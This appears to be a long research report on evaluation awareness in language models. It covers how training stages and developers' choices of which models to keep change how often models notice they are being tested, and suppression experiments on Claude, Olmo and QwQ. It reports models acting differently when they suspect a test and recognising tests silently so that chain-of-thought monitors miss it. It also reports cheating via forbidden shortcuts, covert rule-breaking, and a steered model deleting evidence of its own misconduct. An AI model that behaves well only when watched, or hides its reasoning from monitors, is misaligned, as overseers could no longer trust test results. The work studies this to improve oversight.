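which is lowest at q = s. If 21% of the examples contain the remark, the gradient raises the rate of a model that makes it less often than that and lowers the rate of a model that makes it more often. It doesn't matter whether the remark helped DeepSeek-R1 answer well. In reinforcement learning a habit must go along with higher reward to gain strength, but in imitation it only has to be in the examples.

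Safety prompts account for about 86,000 of the 2.25 million supervised examples, or under 4%. If the 21% rate holds across all of them, around 18,000 examples contain a remark, less than 1% of the dataset. But the model learns what to write given the prompt, so a small share of the data can determine how it responds to harmful requests without changing how it does mathematics.

The developers don't appear to have looked for this. The filters that Ettinger and colleagues describe removed other traces of the models that wrote the text, such as mentions of other developers and long runs of Chinese characters, but not remarks about tests.

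This is a gradient effect. Training with a loss that rewarded imitation changed Olmo's weights, and would have done so even if nobody had ever compared Olmo checkpoints on a safety test. The published record also doesn't show the developers choosing training data based on safety results. When the team trained small trial models to decide which data to include, it reported their scores on knowledge, mathematics, coding and instruction-following, but not safety.

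But DeepSeek-R1 already had the habit before Olmo was trained. It could have come from DeepSeek's own reinforcement learning, from text written by an even older model, or from the checkpoints that DeepSeek's staff chose. Olmo's data can't distinguish between these. Supporters of the gradient explanation can count the copying as evidence that training transmits awareness, but not that training created it.

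Copying also makes surveys of open models harder to interpret. Developers often train on text from the same few strong models, and Ettinger and colleagues believe that the smaller Qwen3 models learned from Qwen's largest one. A habit can pass this way through several generations of models and between companies, so ten open models that all mention tests may not be ten independent cases.

### Why did preference training lower the rate?

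The fall after DPO is harder to explain. The chosen responses mention tests five times as often as the rejected ones, so a method that favours chosen responses should have made the remarks more common. The two researchers suggested that the model learned to make fewer remarks because many of the chosen responses lacked them, and the rate in those responses was well below the 21% in the supervised data. That explanation would be right if the model were simply imitating the chosen responses. As the formula above shows, a model that makes the remark 15% of the time and then imitates text containing it 8% of the time will drift down towards 8%.

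DPO works differently, as several readers pointed out. For each pair, its loss is

−log σ(β × [log π(chosen)/π₀(chosen) − log π(rejected)/π₀(rejected)]),

where π is the probability that the model now gives a response, π₀ the probability before this stage, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), and β a constant that controls how far the model moves. Only the contrast between the two responses enters the loss.

Reduce each response to one fact, whether it mentions a test. Let chosen responses do so with probability c and rejected ones with probability r, independently, and let q₀ and q be the model's rates before and after. If both responses in a pair contain the remark, or neither does, the two terms cancel and the pair has no effect on q. The chosen response alone contains it in a share c(1 − r) of pairs, and the rejected response alone in a share r(1 − c). Minimising the loss over the remaining pairs gives

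log[q/(1 − q)] = log[q₀/(1 − q₀)] + (1/β) × log[c(1 − r) / (r(1 − c))].

The last term is positive whenever c is larger than r. At the measured rates of 8% for c and 1.6% for r, only the chosen response contains a remark in 7.9% of pairs, and only the rejected one does in 1.5%, a ratio of about 5.3. With β set to 1 for illustration, a model that started at 10% would end at about 37%. The rate in the earlier supervised data affects the result only through q₀.

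The researchers' explanation is at best incomplete. The toy calculation must also leave out something important, because it predicts a rise and the checkpoint shows a fall. The missing factor may be the rest of the response. Every pair contains one response from a capable model and one from a model about fifty times smaller, and the two differ in coherence, correctness and style as well as in remarks about tests. The gradient acts on all of these differences at once. If it made Olmo decide more quickly how to handle a harmful request, the model would write less about the user's motives, and remarks about tests could become rarer even though the chosen responses contain more of them.

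The loss also falls if both responses become less probable, as long as the rejected one loses more. The probability they lose goes to text that appears in neither response, and c and r don't determine how common the remarks are in that text. Safety prompts make up only about 6% of the DPO data, so the other 94% may have changed how the model reasons in general.

DPO can extend what a model learned from imitation as well as weaken it. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) tracked the model's recognition of its own writing through the same 32B checkpoints. This recognition shows up as lower uncertainty about the next word when the model reads text it generated. It appeared with supervised fine-tuning, but only when the text was marked as the assistant's turn. DPO extended it to text without that marking, and reinforcement learning strengthened it modestly. That DPO extended this trait but suppressed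 remarks about tests suggests that the suppression comes from how those remarks relate to the rest of the preferred responses.

Researchers could test whether the remarks in the data caused the fall by repeating the stage using only pairs in which both responses mention a test or neither does. If the rate still fell, the remarks could not be the cause. The institute released only one DPO checkpoint, so the fall could have been gradual or sudden. The two researchers are trying to reproduce the stage with more checkpoints. The institute also chose its checkpoint after trying several learning rates and dataset sizes, so another candidate might have shown a smaller fall.

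### Recognition and remarks, stage by stage

The puzzle looks narrower after an August 2026 study in which Heidari and colleagues gave 1,000 prompts from MASK, a benchmark of honesty under pressure, to four checkpoints of each Olmo 3 size, with three attempts per prompt. The table shows the share of outputs in which their strict judge found any sign of awareness, and the share in which it found an explicit statement of awareness or an answer shaped to suit the evaluator.

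| Stage | 7B, any sign | 7B, explicit | 32B, any sign | 32B, explicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.5% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.5% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 3.7% | 0.2% | 3.4% | 0.1% |
| DPO | 2.5% | 0.2% | 3.8% | 0.1% |
| Reinforcement learning | 3.2% | 0.2% | 6.1% | 0.1% |

On these prompts, the 32B model's awareness does not fall after DPO. The small rise from 3.4% to 3.8% could easily be chance. The 7B model's awareness does fall, though less than the researchers saw on harmful requests. Perhaps DPO mostly changed how the model deliberates about refusing, which an honesty benchmark seldom requires.

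Reinforcement learning again raised the rate, most clearly in the 32B model, but almost all the growth in the table is in the category for weak or ambiguous hints. Explicit statements were most common in the base model of each size, at about 10 and 16 of 3,000 outputs. This report counts verbalized evaluation awareness only when a model states that it may be in a test, so by that definition the study doesn't confirm that later training increases it. The study may have missed some cases because it cut off outputs after 1,024 tokens (fragments of text), while the reasoning models' attempts during reinforcement learning averaged more than 10,000.

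Heidari and colleagues also examined the models' internal activations. They reused 16 pairs of prompts from earlier work by Hua and colleagues, in which the prompts in each pair differed only in whether they suggested a real user or an evaluation. They averaged the differences in activations across the pairs to get a direction that separates the two kinds of prompt, then tested whether it could tell new benchmark prompts from real conversations. It did so to some extent in the base models and considerably better after supervised fine-tuning, with little further change through DPO and reinforcement learning.

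The direction hardly changed after supervised fine-tuning. The researchers compared directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two directions are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. The similarity was at least 0.998 between any two of the three stages after the base model, but only 0.72 for the 7B model and 0.83 for the 32B model between the base model and those later stages.

The internal signal and the remarks both increase with supervised fine-tuning. After that, the signal stays flat, while the 32B model's remarks become more common with reinforcement learning. As mentioned in the previous section, the two are only weakly linked on individual prompts. This is true at every stage, and reading the activations at the end of the model's response, after any remark, doesn't strengthen the link.

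The researchers could still produce more remarks by pushing the activations towards the evaluation side, so the direction can influence what the model writes. In the 7B model, the effect grew after each stage. In the 32B model, it was strongest in the base version, weakened after supervised fine-tuning and DPO, and recovered somewhat after reinforcement learning.

This fits the o3 run, in which the model mentioned tests far more often without getting measurably better at recognising them. In both models, reinforcement learning seems to have changed mainly how readily the model mentions tests. But the evidence from Olmo is limited, because the signal comes from one simple direction and real conversations differ from benchmark prompts in topic, length and style. A better probe might find that recognition grew too.

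### What reinforcement learning contributes

The remarks in the supervised data explain much of the earlier rise, but the later rise has no similar explanation. In reinforcement learning the model trains on its own attempts. The institute didn't publish those, so no one outside it can check whether attempts that mentioned a test or a grader earned more reward.

One reader suggested that such thoughts arise when a checking program accepts only some of the valid answers, so the model has to guess which form will pass. This could happen in Olmo's training, where a response to an instruction-following task earns its reward only if it meets every constraint. The model's score on one unseen benchmark of such tasks rose from 47.6 to 68.1 during the extension, one of its largest gains. If guessing what a checker will accept helps on these tasks, the update described in the previous section would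 make such guessing more common, and the model would already have picked up some of the habit from DeepSeek-R1's remarks. But it is still a conjecture that guessing at a format leads a model to suspect that a user is testing it.

The rise could also be due to drift. Many recipes include a penalty that keeps the model close to where it started. The Olmo team left it out to allow freer updates, so a habit that neither helped nor hurt could change by chance. The rise appeared on all five benchmarks, but all five results come from the same run, so they don't rule out drift. A run with randomly assigned rewards would be a better test.

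The institute has also released 7B models that went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, without a supervised stage that trained them to imitate DeepSeek-R1's answers. Some were trained on mathematics alone and others on code, instructions or chat. If remarks about tests become more common in the instruction-following run but not in the mathematics run, that would support the guess about narrow checkers. The comparison would not be perfectly clean, because the base model was already trained on some reasoning traces, but anyone with enough computing power could run it.

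### From a small open model to frontier systems

Olmo 3 is a modest model by the standards of the leading companies. Ettinger and colleagues put the cost of training it at about $2.75 million. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) measured internal signs of awareness in 15 models of up to 70 billion parameters and found that larger models showed more of them. If that trend continues, a frontier model recognises more tests than Olmo, and its rates at each stage could be different.

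The supervised stage may be the least representative of how leading companies train their models. A company can write its own examples or generate them with its earlier models, and outsiders don't know how many of those examples mention tests. The Olmo results show that awareness can come from such examples, but not that it usually does. The drop in awareness after DPO is even harder to generalise from, because it comes from one checkpoint and an unusual set of preference pairs.

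Other evidence also supports a rise during reinforcement learning. The o3 result goes in the same direction, and *where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that Anthropic saw awareness increase steadily during reinforcement learning of Claude Opus 4.5. The same essay describes a case that is harder to interpret. On one set of scenarios designed to tempt the model into misbehaving, the rate at which Claude Sonnet 4.5 remarked that it was being tested rose from 20% to 80% over post-training, and Anthropic found that those scenarios closely resembled some it had used in training. An outsider who saw only the rise could not have distinguished the effect of this resemblance from that of ordinary capability training. With Olmo, outsiders can at least read the training prompts to look for similar overlap.

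The increase in Olmo was also much smaller, about 1.5 times compared with tenfold for o3. The scenes, judges and starting rates differ, so the two figures don't measure how strongly each run affected the habit. A large company's run is longer and includes many more kinds of task, which might produce a bigger effect, but the Olmo results can't confirm that. They do show that remarks about tests can become more common during reinforcement learning on published prompts that include no safety dataset. Developers had almost no opportunity to choose the more aware model during that stretch of training.

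## How could developers' choices favour awareness without training on it?

Olmo's developers had almost nothing to choose between during that stretch of training. A company preparing a commercial model usually has more options. If its safety tests favour aware models, choosing models by their test results can make awareness more common, even though no model is trained on those tests.

### A pass mark and a pool of candidates

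Suppose a developer keeps the candidate models that pass a safety test, discards the rest and builds the next generation from the survivors, and that generation inherits some of their evaluation awareness. If aware candidates pass the test more often than unaware ones, they make up a larger share of the survivors than of the original pool.

Let a be the share of candidates that are aware, P their pass rate, and U the pass rate of the others. After one round the share is

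a′ = aP / [aP + (1 − a)U].

In an example with invented numbers, 20 of 100 candidates are aware. Aware candidates pass 90% of the time and the others 60%, so 18 aware candidates and 48 others pass, and the aware share rises from 20% to 27%. If each new generation fully inherits the share among those that passed and faces the same test, the share reaches 36% after the second round and 46% after the third. Each round multiplies the odds of awareness by P/U, here 1.5, so reaching 90% would take nine rounds.

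A test that nearly every candidate passes hardly selects at all. If aware candidates pass 99% of the time and unaware ones 96%, one round raises the aware share, a, from 20% to only 20.5%. If no candidate is aware at the start, a stays at zero however strict the test is.

The same process reduces awareness if awareness makes a model less likely to pass. With the two pass rates in the example swapped, awareness falls from 20% to 14% in one round. This could happen, since Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports on six OpenAI models that did worse on a safety test than in comparable real use.

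With p̄ for the average pass rate of the whole pool, the same result can be written as

a′ − a = a × (P − p̄) / p̄.

This has the same form as the formula for reinforcement learning in the section on o3, but reinforcement learning compares an enormous number of rollouts on training tasks, while developers can compare only relatively few whole models on safety tests. If each candidate has a 2% chance of being aware, a pool of ten contains no aware candidate 82% of the time, and the developer's choice then can't favour awareness.

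Real candidates aren't simply aware or unaware. They recognise tests more or less often, and the general rule for a trait of this kind is

change in average awareness = Cov(awareness, chance of being kept) / average chance of being kept.

The covariance is large only if candidates differ in awareness and developers are more likely to keep the more aware ones. How much real candidates differ is an empirical question. The covariance can be large even if awareness doesn't cause better results. If the more capable candidates both recognise more tests and follow instructions more reliably, a developer who keeps them for their reliability also keeps the more aware candidates.

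A good test score also doesn't show why a model behaved well. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* points out that developers' checks often work against the incentives of training. Training may favour a model that simply wants reward, but developers can expose such a model with what the essay calls an honest test, in which they credibly offer it high reward for doing something harmful. The reward-seeker will accept. A model with the motives its developers intended will decline, but so will a model that mainly wants to be released. The essay concludes that developers' choices should ideally favour the intended motives, but may also favour a competent schemer, a model that behaves well to gain influence later.

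How strongly selection favours awareness depends on how many candidates would pass without it. If most behave well whether or not they notice the test, aware and unaware candidates pass at nearly the same rate, so selection favours awareness only slightly. The effect is strongest when good conduct is rare and recognising the test is the main way to pass.

### What the next model inherits

If every generation starts from the same 20% rate of awareness, selection gives each released model a 27% chance of being aware. Awareness can keep rising over many releases only if the models that developers keep pass something on to the next generation.

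Developers' choices can pass awareness to a new model most directly through the weights. If a developer continues training from a checkpoint it kept, as the Olmo team did when it extended version 3 into version 3.1, the new model starts with everything the old one had learned, including traits that no test measured.

Developers often train a new model from scratch and reuse only the recipe, which includes the settings, data mixture, tasks and graders. This passes on only what the recipe reliably produces. If a candidate became unusually aware because its recipe included many tasks with hidden checks, the next model will probably become aware too. An effect that came from the chance order of the training examples disappears in the next run. Selecting recipes is therefore more likely to have a lasting effect than selecting the luckiest checkpoint of a single run.

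The model that developers keep can also write training data for its successor. Anthropic discloses in the system card for Claude Opus 4.5, the report released with the model, that some of the supervised data included reasoning text from earlier models. If those models often remarked on tests, the new one could learn to do the same, as Olmo did from DeepSeek-R1. Training on this text is more certain to pass on such remarks than any recognition of tests that the earlier models didn't write down. Developers can also prevent some of this transfer by choosing which transcripts to use. For the later Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic screened some of the data based on earlier models' transcripts with filters that had access to the reasoning.

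Inheritance through data is a mixed case in this report's terms, since people chose which model would write the examples, perhaps partly because of its safety scores. Inheritance through the recipe is harder to classify, because the gradient makes all the changes to the model within each run, but developers chose the tasks and settings based on earlier comparisons.

Awareness can stop rising if each new pool inherits only part of the gain from selection. Suppose new training pulls each pool's awareness halfway back from the level of the models that passed towards 20%. With the same pass rates as before, awareness then levels off at about 29% in the pool and about 38% among the models that pass. For awareness to keep rising, the tests would have to favour it more strongly, new models would have to inherit more of the gain, or training would have to make each new pool more aware than the last.

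### Turning caught misbehaviour into tests

Selection can become more persistent when developers turn misbehaviour caught in real use into new tests. In OpenAI's study, Schoen and Nitishinskaya warn that metagaming may be "continually selected for" in this way. They worry about a model that behaves well when it thinks someone is monitoring it and misbehaves when it thinks nobody is.

Suppose that such a model misjudges a situation and misbehaves where a monitor can catch it. The company turns the incident into a test and adjusts its models until they score well, which engineers call hill climbing. But when the model correctly judges that nobody is watching, its misbehaviour goes unnoticed and no new test follows. Over many rounds, the company corrects only the cases in which the model guessed wrong about the monitoring. The surviving models could then be better at working out where the monitors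 are without behaving any better where there are none.

This argument is about what could happen, and Schoen and Nitishinskaya don't measure whether it does. They do note that OpenAI has become significantly more cautious about overfitting to tests built from real use, though it still considers them worth running. Overfitting here means improving on particular tests without improving the behaviour they are supposed to measure.

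In its April 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic acknowledges that a developer can overfit a model to its tests without training on them, by repeatedly changing the training and rerunning the tests when there are many possible changes to choose from. Anthropic lets the results of its audits and monitoring influence training indirectly, but describes a procedure meant to limit this overfitting. It holds its broadest checks in reserve, including audits and the monitoring of real use. When staff find a problem through these checks, they build a simple test that recreates it and try out fixes on that test alone. They then take the training data for the fix from a third source, separate from both the test and the original checks.

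Anthropic followed a similar principle after early internal use of Mythos Preview revealed destructive and unauthorised actions. It added training tasks that penalise such actions, and developed them without checking how they affected results on any alignment test. It considers the risk of overfitting low. In its sabotage risk report on the earlier Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic says it generates many new test scenarios for each run and used none of them in training.

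These precautions should work well against memorisation, since a model can't have memorised a scene that didn't exist during its training. They protect less against a general habit of suspecting tests, which works equally well in new and old scenes if both look staged. Holding the broadest checks in reserve also doesn't entirely remove their influence. If a bad audit result leads staff to look for a fix, the audit has influenced which model the company releases, even though nobody trained on it.

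### Is rejecting a model different from training it?

There is a good argument against treating any use of a test as a weaker form of training on it, as people who worry about these feedback loops sometimes do.

Suppose a developer has a long list of training ideas, only 10% of which would produce an aligned model (one with the goals its developers intended). The developer has a fairly good test, which 90% of aligned models pass and 90% of misaligned models fail. But the test is easy to fool, because any misaligned model that fails could pass after a small change to its weights.

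Suppose the developer tries ideas at random, tests each finished model and discards the ones that fail. Of 100 models, 10 are aligned, and 9 of those pass. The other 90 are misaligned, and 9 of those also pass. Half of the models that pass are therefore aligned, compared with 10% of all the models. However, the developer has to train between five and six models, on average, to get one that passes.

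Suppose the developer instead adds the test to the training objective. Training then favours whatever changes improve the test result, and a small change is enough to make a misaligned model pass without making it aligned. Nearly every model ends up passing, so the chance that a passing model is aligned stays near 10%. The 50% figure follows arithmetically from the assumptions, but the 10% figure depends on a judgement about which changes gradients tend to produce.

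The argument about alignment has a less comforting implication for awareness. Suppose that the 9 misaligned models that passed did so because they recognised the test, and that none of the other 91 candidates recognised it. Rejecting the models that failed then raised awareness from 9% to 50%, slightly more than the fivefold increase in alignment, because models could pass either by being aligned or by recognising the test. If training on the test also taught models to pass by recognising it, awareness would be even higher, near 90%. Both methods favour awareness in this example, but only training creates aware models that weren't already in the pool.

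However, developers use the scores of earlier attempts to decide what to try next, rather than drawing ideas at random, and they usually want the highest possible score, not just a pass. The more they do this, the closer they come to doing by hand what a gradient does automatically. Even so, machine learning researchers routinely choose among models by their scores on data held back from training, and this causes much less overfitting than training on the same data would.

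A stronger objection is that the attempts aren't independent. The same people, with the same assumptions, think up most of the ideas on the list, and the resulting models share most of their data and design. In the extreme case, there is a 10% chance that all of the ideas work and a 90% chance that none does. If the first model passes, the chance that it is aligned is still 50%. But if the first fails and the second passes, the two results cancel out, and the chance that the second is aligned is back to 10%. If four models fail and the fifth passes, the chance that the fifth is aligned is less than 1 in 6,000. If the attempts were independent, a model that passed would have a 50% chance of being aligned, however many had failed before it.

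The 50% also depends on two numbers that training can change. Bayes' rule gives

odds(aligned, given a pass) = [P(pass | aligned) / P(pass | misaligned)] × odds(aligned).

The last factor is the base rate, the share of models that are aligned before testing. The ratio in brackets measures how well the test separates aligned models from misaligned ones. Training on a test usually weakens it, but may also raise the base rate, especially early on, before a model is capable enough to fake the result. If training raised the base rate from 10% to 60% but made the test useless, a passing model would be aligned 60% of the time, compared with 50% from rejection alone. A developer who can afford only one or two full-sized runs may have to rely on the base rate, because discarding five models for each one released is too expensive.

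Correlated attempts weaken the selection explanation, because candidates that share a recipe probably resemble each other in awareness as well as in alignment, which leaves the developer little to choose between. The two factors also suggest how awareness could ruin a test without selection. Suppose that capability training makes every candidate good at recognising tests. The misaligned candidates then pass almost as often as the aligned ones, so the ratio in brackets falls towards 1 and the developer sees excellent results. Selection adds almost nothing to awareness here, because all the candidates pass and are already aware.

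### Selection over many generations, in simulation

A simulation is an easier place than a company to study whether small preferences add up over many generations. Eicher (2026) built one from abstract beliefs in *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*. The study measured no language model, and none of its beliefs represents evaluation awareness, which the paper mentions only as motivation.

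Each simulated model is a collection of beliefs, and each belief has two numbers. Its value v is the good or harm it does in the world, and its signal a is how good it looks on an alignment test. A belief is deceptive if it does harm but looks good, that is, if v is below zero and a is above zero. A test question activates some of a model's beliefs, and the model's score F is the average signal of the activated beliefs. The simulation then picks parents for the next generation, with a probability proportional to

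exp(βF),

where β sets how strongly test scores matter. In the simplest version, children are exact copies of their parents.

The most important parameter is ρ, the correlation between value and signal. It describes how well the test tracks what matters. In the starting population, the expected share of deceptive beliefs is

1/4 − arcsin(ρ)/(2π),

which is 25% if the test is unrelated to real value, about 10% at ρ = 0.8, and zero if the test is perfect. After selection, the share was 34.7% at ρ = 0 and still zero at ρ = 1. The rise at ρ = 0 makes sense, because selection favours beliefs that look good, and with a worthless test half of those are harmful.

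Eicher also drew beliefs from three clusters: benign ones that do good and look good, neutral ones, and deceptive ones. When the deceptive cluster supplied 10% of the initial beliefs, deceptive beliefs made up 31.8% at the end. The two figures measure different things, so they don't show that the deceptive share tripled. The 10% counts only beliefs drawn from the deceptive cluster, while the 31.8% counts every belief that does harm and looks good, including many from the neutral cluster, whose average value is barely above zero. If the other two clusters supplied equal shares, and values and signals varied independently within each cluster with a standard deviation between 0.3 and 1, then 23 to 26% of the initial beliefs would have counted as deceptive. On those assumptions, selection raised the deceptive share from that range to 31.8%.

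The strength of selection, β, mattered little in the simplest version. The final share of deceptive beliefs stayed between 19% and about 21% for every value Eicher tried. Because children were exact copies, the population soon consisted of near-identical models, and even a strict test had no meaningful differences left to select on. Stronger selection mostly made the population uniform sooner.

This changed when the simulation sometimes swapped a child's belief for a random new one. At the strongest setting of β, these mutations raised the final test score from 0.698 to 0.962. Eicher compares them to the changes that new data and fine-tuning make between one language model and the next. If the comparison holds, developer selection can keep raising a trait over many releases only if training keeps supplying new differences. Traits may also spread without improving scores themselves. When one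 question activates several related beliefs, a belief that looks bad can survive alongside others that look good, as a gene can spread because it sits next to a useful one.

In the simulation, replacing test questions to target common deceptive beliefs did not help alone, and slightly lowered the average value of the final population. Steadily improving the link between signal and value cut the share of deceptive beliefs by 4.4 percentage points, and combining both measures with mutation cut it by 8.7 points.

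Under its assumptions, the simulation shows that selection on an imperfect test can favour harmful traits that look good. It can't show how strong this effect is in real development, because it chooses parents at random, weighted by test scores, while a company deliberately picks a few models for many reasons, including cost, speed and programming skill.

### When developers reject models that talk about tests

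Developers often notice awareness because models write about it, contrary to what has been assumed so far. When a model repeatedly writes that it is in a test, its results are hard to interpret, so a developer might prefer a candidate that makes fewer such remarks. This selects against *visible* awareness but doesn't necessarily make models worse at recognising tests.

In the same invented pool of 100 candidates, suppose 15 of the 20 aware ones mention tests and 5 recognise them silently. All 20 pass the safety test 90% of the time, and the other 80 candidates pass 60% of the time. The developer then rejects half of the passing candidates that mention tests. Among the remaining models, the share that mentions tests falls from 15% to about 11%, while the share that recognises them silently rises from 5% to nearly 8%. Total awareness barely changes, from 20% to 19%, but a judge that reads only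 the chain of thought would report a clear drop in awareness.

A drop in remarks from one release to the next doesn't prove selection, because training can produce the same pattern. Schoen and Nitishinskaya warn that training against a model's written reasoning may only teach it to avoid detection. Companies can also do this by accident. In about 8% of the reinforcement learning episodes for Mythos Preview, a technical error gave the code that computes rewards access to the chain of thought. Anthropic considers it plausible that this affected the model's ability to reason without writing its reasoning down.

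Anthropic's stated norms should weaken the preference for silence. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that the document setting out how Claude should behave allows the model to flag a suspected test, as long as it acts as if the consequences may be real. Anthropic also looks for awareness in the model's activations. By its measure, 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2 showed internal awareness connected to something the model chose to do, compared with 32 to 36% for three earlier models. A developer could use such a measure to reject silently aware candidates too, though only those it detects. The higher figure for Mythos 5.2 suggests that either Anthropic didn't select strongly against this kind of awareness or other forces outweighed the selection.

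Developers can also filter training data to reduce visible awareness, but this has failed at least once. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Hobbhahn of Apollo Research describes an experiment in training a model not to scheme. The researchers removed every example transcript that showed evaluation awareness and trained on the rest, but awareness still rose during a very small training run. Hobbhahn takes this as a sign that any developer who trains modern models with reinforcement learning should expect awareness to rise by default. The researchers had selected against awareness, so it is hard to attribute the rise to their choices.

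The rise in awareness during Claude Opus 4.5's training, mentioned in the previous section, also came after an attempt to prevent it. Anthropic had removed the parts of its training that it suspected of encouraging remarks about tests in the earlier Claude Sonnet 4.5, including scenarios that give a model a chance to seriously misbehave. It added nothing to discourage the remarks. According to Anthropic, an early snapshot of Opus 4.5 made fewer of them than Sonnet 4.5, but the rate later rose to about Sonnet 4.5's level. Anthropic suspects it partly caused the rise by training the model to think about the motives behind users' requests, since one possible motive is to test the model.

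The company also stopped using some of its most recognisable test scenarios as its main evidence about misconduct by AI agents. This reduces the selection pressure for evaluation awareness without changing any model, because recognising a test helps a candidate model less when developers give that test less weight.

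## Does recognising a test help a model pass it?

The selection explanation works only if more aware models get better test results, which was assumed in most of the examples in the previous section. Researchers have measured whether this is true of real models, and their findings vary from test to test.

Suppose a model behaves well in a share b of the rollouts where it doesn't recognise a test, and in a share b + d of those where it does. If it recognises the test in a share w of all rollouts, then

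score = b + w × d.

If two candidates differ only in w, their scores differ by d times the gap in w. To use invented numbers, if one recognises the test 5% of the time and the other 10%, and recognition raises the rate of good conduct by 10 percentage points, their scores differ by half a percentage point. If d is negative, the candidate that recognises the test less often scores higher.

Measuring d is hard, partly because a model would often handle the most test-like prompts well anyway. The most informative experiments therefore change the model's awareness and keep the prompt the same.

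### Suppressing recognition in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 describes an experiment that gave the model 100 honeypots, staged scenes that tempt a model to misbehave. In one, the model could delete evidence of its own misconduct during a maintenance window when nothing would log the deletion. In over 80% of the scenes, the model remarked that it was being tested, and it misbehaved in none of the 100.

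The researchers then collected fourteen directions in the model's activations that might represent awareness of being tested. Ten were features, which are recurring patterns extracted by an interpretability tool, with labels such as "fake or suspicious content". The other four came from contrasting prompts, such as one announcing a fictional scenario and one announcing a real one. They pushed the model's activations away from one direction at a time and reran the honeypots.

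Every direction they tried made the remarks rarer. Some also made the model misbehave, in at most 8 to 9% of scenes, though for most directions the rate was 1 to 5% or stayed at zero. Pushing against ten random features reduced the remarks less and produced no misbehaviour, so the misbehaviour wasn't simply the result of disturbing the network hard enough.

In one scene, the model originally refused to delete incriminating files without mentioning a test, but deleted them after the push. This suggests that it had recognised the test without saying so, and that this contributed to its refusal. But the altered model also deleted the files without any reasoning about whether it should, which is unusual when the unaltered model misbehaves, and Anthropic accepts that the push may just have damaged its reasoning.

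The effect was weaker on other tests. In 50 scenes about sabotaging research, the model always remarked on the test and never misbehaved. Suppression raised misbehaviour to a few percent, or one to a few scenes. In scenes about financial crime, the model remarked on the test only 10% of the time, and it never misbehaved, whichever direction the researchers suppressed. In longer conversations run by an automated auditor, suppressing several of the directions made the model behave worse, mostly by going along with harmful instructions.

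The previous model, Claude Sonnet 4, misbehaved in about 11% of the honeypots and over 40% of the sabotage scenes. Awareness could therefore account for most of the newer model's improvement on the honeypots, but only a small part of its improvement on sabotage. The experiment may understate the role of awareness, because suppression didn't always eliminate the remarks. It may also overstate that role, because Anthropic adjusted the strength of the push by hand to get the largest visible effect without garbling the output, and because the 8 to 9% is the highest result from many directions.

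Anthropic also ran the experiment on an earlier snapshot of Sonnet 4.5, which made fewer remarks about being tested than the final model and misbehaved slightly more. Suppression increased the snapshot's misbehaviour more than it increased the final model's, in some cases to above Sonnet 4's level. Anthropic concludes that awareness probably explains some of the decline in misbehaviour over training, but that the model also improved in ways unrelated to awareness. In similar later experiments on Claude Opus 4.5, suppression again made the remarks rarer but hardly changed how often the model misbehaved.

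### Does suppression remove something else as well?

In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Hobbhahn says the Sonnet 4.5 results are what one would expect if the model's good behaviour depended on awareness. But the results would look the same if the suppressed directions mixed awareness with good behaviour. Anthropic thinks this is unlikely, because neither the contrasting prompts nor the features seem to be about right and wrong, but it can't rule it out.

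Feng and colleagues tested for such a mixture in the open reasoning model QwQ-32B. They looked for neurons, the individual units of a network, whose activity differed most between sentences that mention a test and the rest of the same chains of thought. They then held 5,000 of these neurons at their average activity in the rest of the text. Across QwQ-32B and three Olmo 3 checkpoints, the rate of remarks about being tested had ranged from 12.6 to 51.8%, and this reduced it to 1.4% or less. Doing the same to 5,000 random neurons had little effect.

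Freezing the test-related neurons also made QwQ-32B refuse fewer harmful requests, even in rollouts where the model never mentioned a test. The loss of such mentions explained only 4 to 10% of the drop in refusals.

Much of the rest of the drop occurred because an active neuron adds a fixed vector to the model's internal state, and many of these neurons' vectors pointed partly in the direction that makes the model refuse. When the researchers froze the neurons again but left this refusal component intact, remarks stayed rare and about half of the lost refusals returned. In an ordinary suppression experiment, they would have attributed that half to awareness. If the shares can be added together, around 40% of the drop remains unexplained, and some of it may come from the model recognising the test without saying so.

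This overlap complicates the Sonnet 4.5 result, but it doesn't necessarily weaken the selection explanation. If the same neurons support both suspicion and refusal, training that strengthens them could make a candidate more suspicious and more likely to refuse. Developers who selected candidates for refusing would then also favour suspicious ones, even if suspicion didn't improve the scores. Feng and colleagues didn't compare rival candidates, so it isn't known whether candidates differ in this way.

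### Editing the model's reasoning

Researchers can also edit a model's written reasoning instead of its activations, as Apollo Research and OpenAI did in their 2025 paper on training models not to scheme. Covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule, became more common when they removed awareness of the evaluation from the reasoning and rarer when they inserted it. The effect is in the same direction as in the Sonnet 4.5 experiment, and this method avoids the main technical worry about that experiment because it doesn't disturb the network. OpenAI has since written that evaluation awareness has already influenced the results of alignment tests, citing work on Sonnet 4.5 and o3.

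Similar edits to the reasoning of open models had little effect. Inserting a remark about testing roughly a third of the way through the reasoning had almost no effect on any of four benchmarks, and deleting spontaneous remarks had only a small one. Even when researchers compared unedited rollouts with and without such remarks, the answers differed by at most 3.7 percentage points, mainly on the safety benchmark, and not at all on the alignment benchmark.

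One possible reason is that recognising the test has often already influenced the model by the time it writes the remark, so deleting the remark changes little. This fits Feng and colleagues' finding that the text itself explains little of the drop in refusals. OpenAI's models may differ because they reason at length about a dilemma and return to what they wrote earlier, but this is a guess.

Remarks about being tested could also have opposite effects that cancel out in an average. Qwen3-32B complied more often when it suspected a test of its ability than when it suspected a test of its boundaries. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* checked whether the remarks caused this by taking rollouts without any remark, adding one, and having the model continue from there. Ten of the eleven added remarks shifted compliance in the predicted direction.

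On a test of refusing harmful requests, d is therefore positive when the model suspects a test of its boundaries and negative when it suspects a test of its ability. A developer who keeps the candidates that refuse most often would select for the first kind of suspicion and against the second. The total rate of awareness could rise, fall or stay the same, depending on how common each kind is among the candidates.

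### Telling the model that it is in a test

In a simpler experiment, peralice (2026, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*) tested models in a honeypot where they could take a forbidden shortcut, with and without this line at the start of the prompt: "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour." Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of rollouts without the line and 7% with it. Its predecessor, Fable 5.1, cheated in 57% without it and 53% with it.

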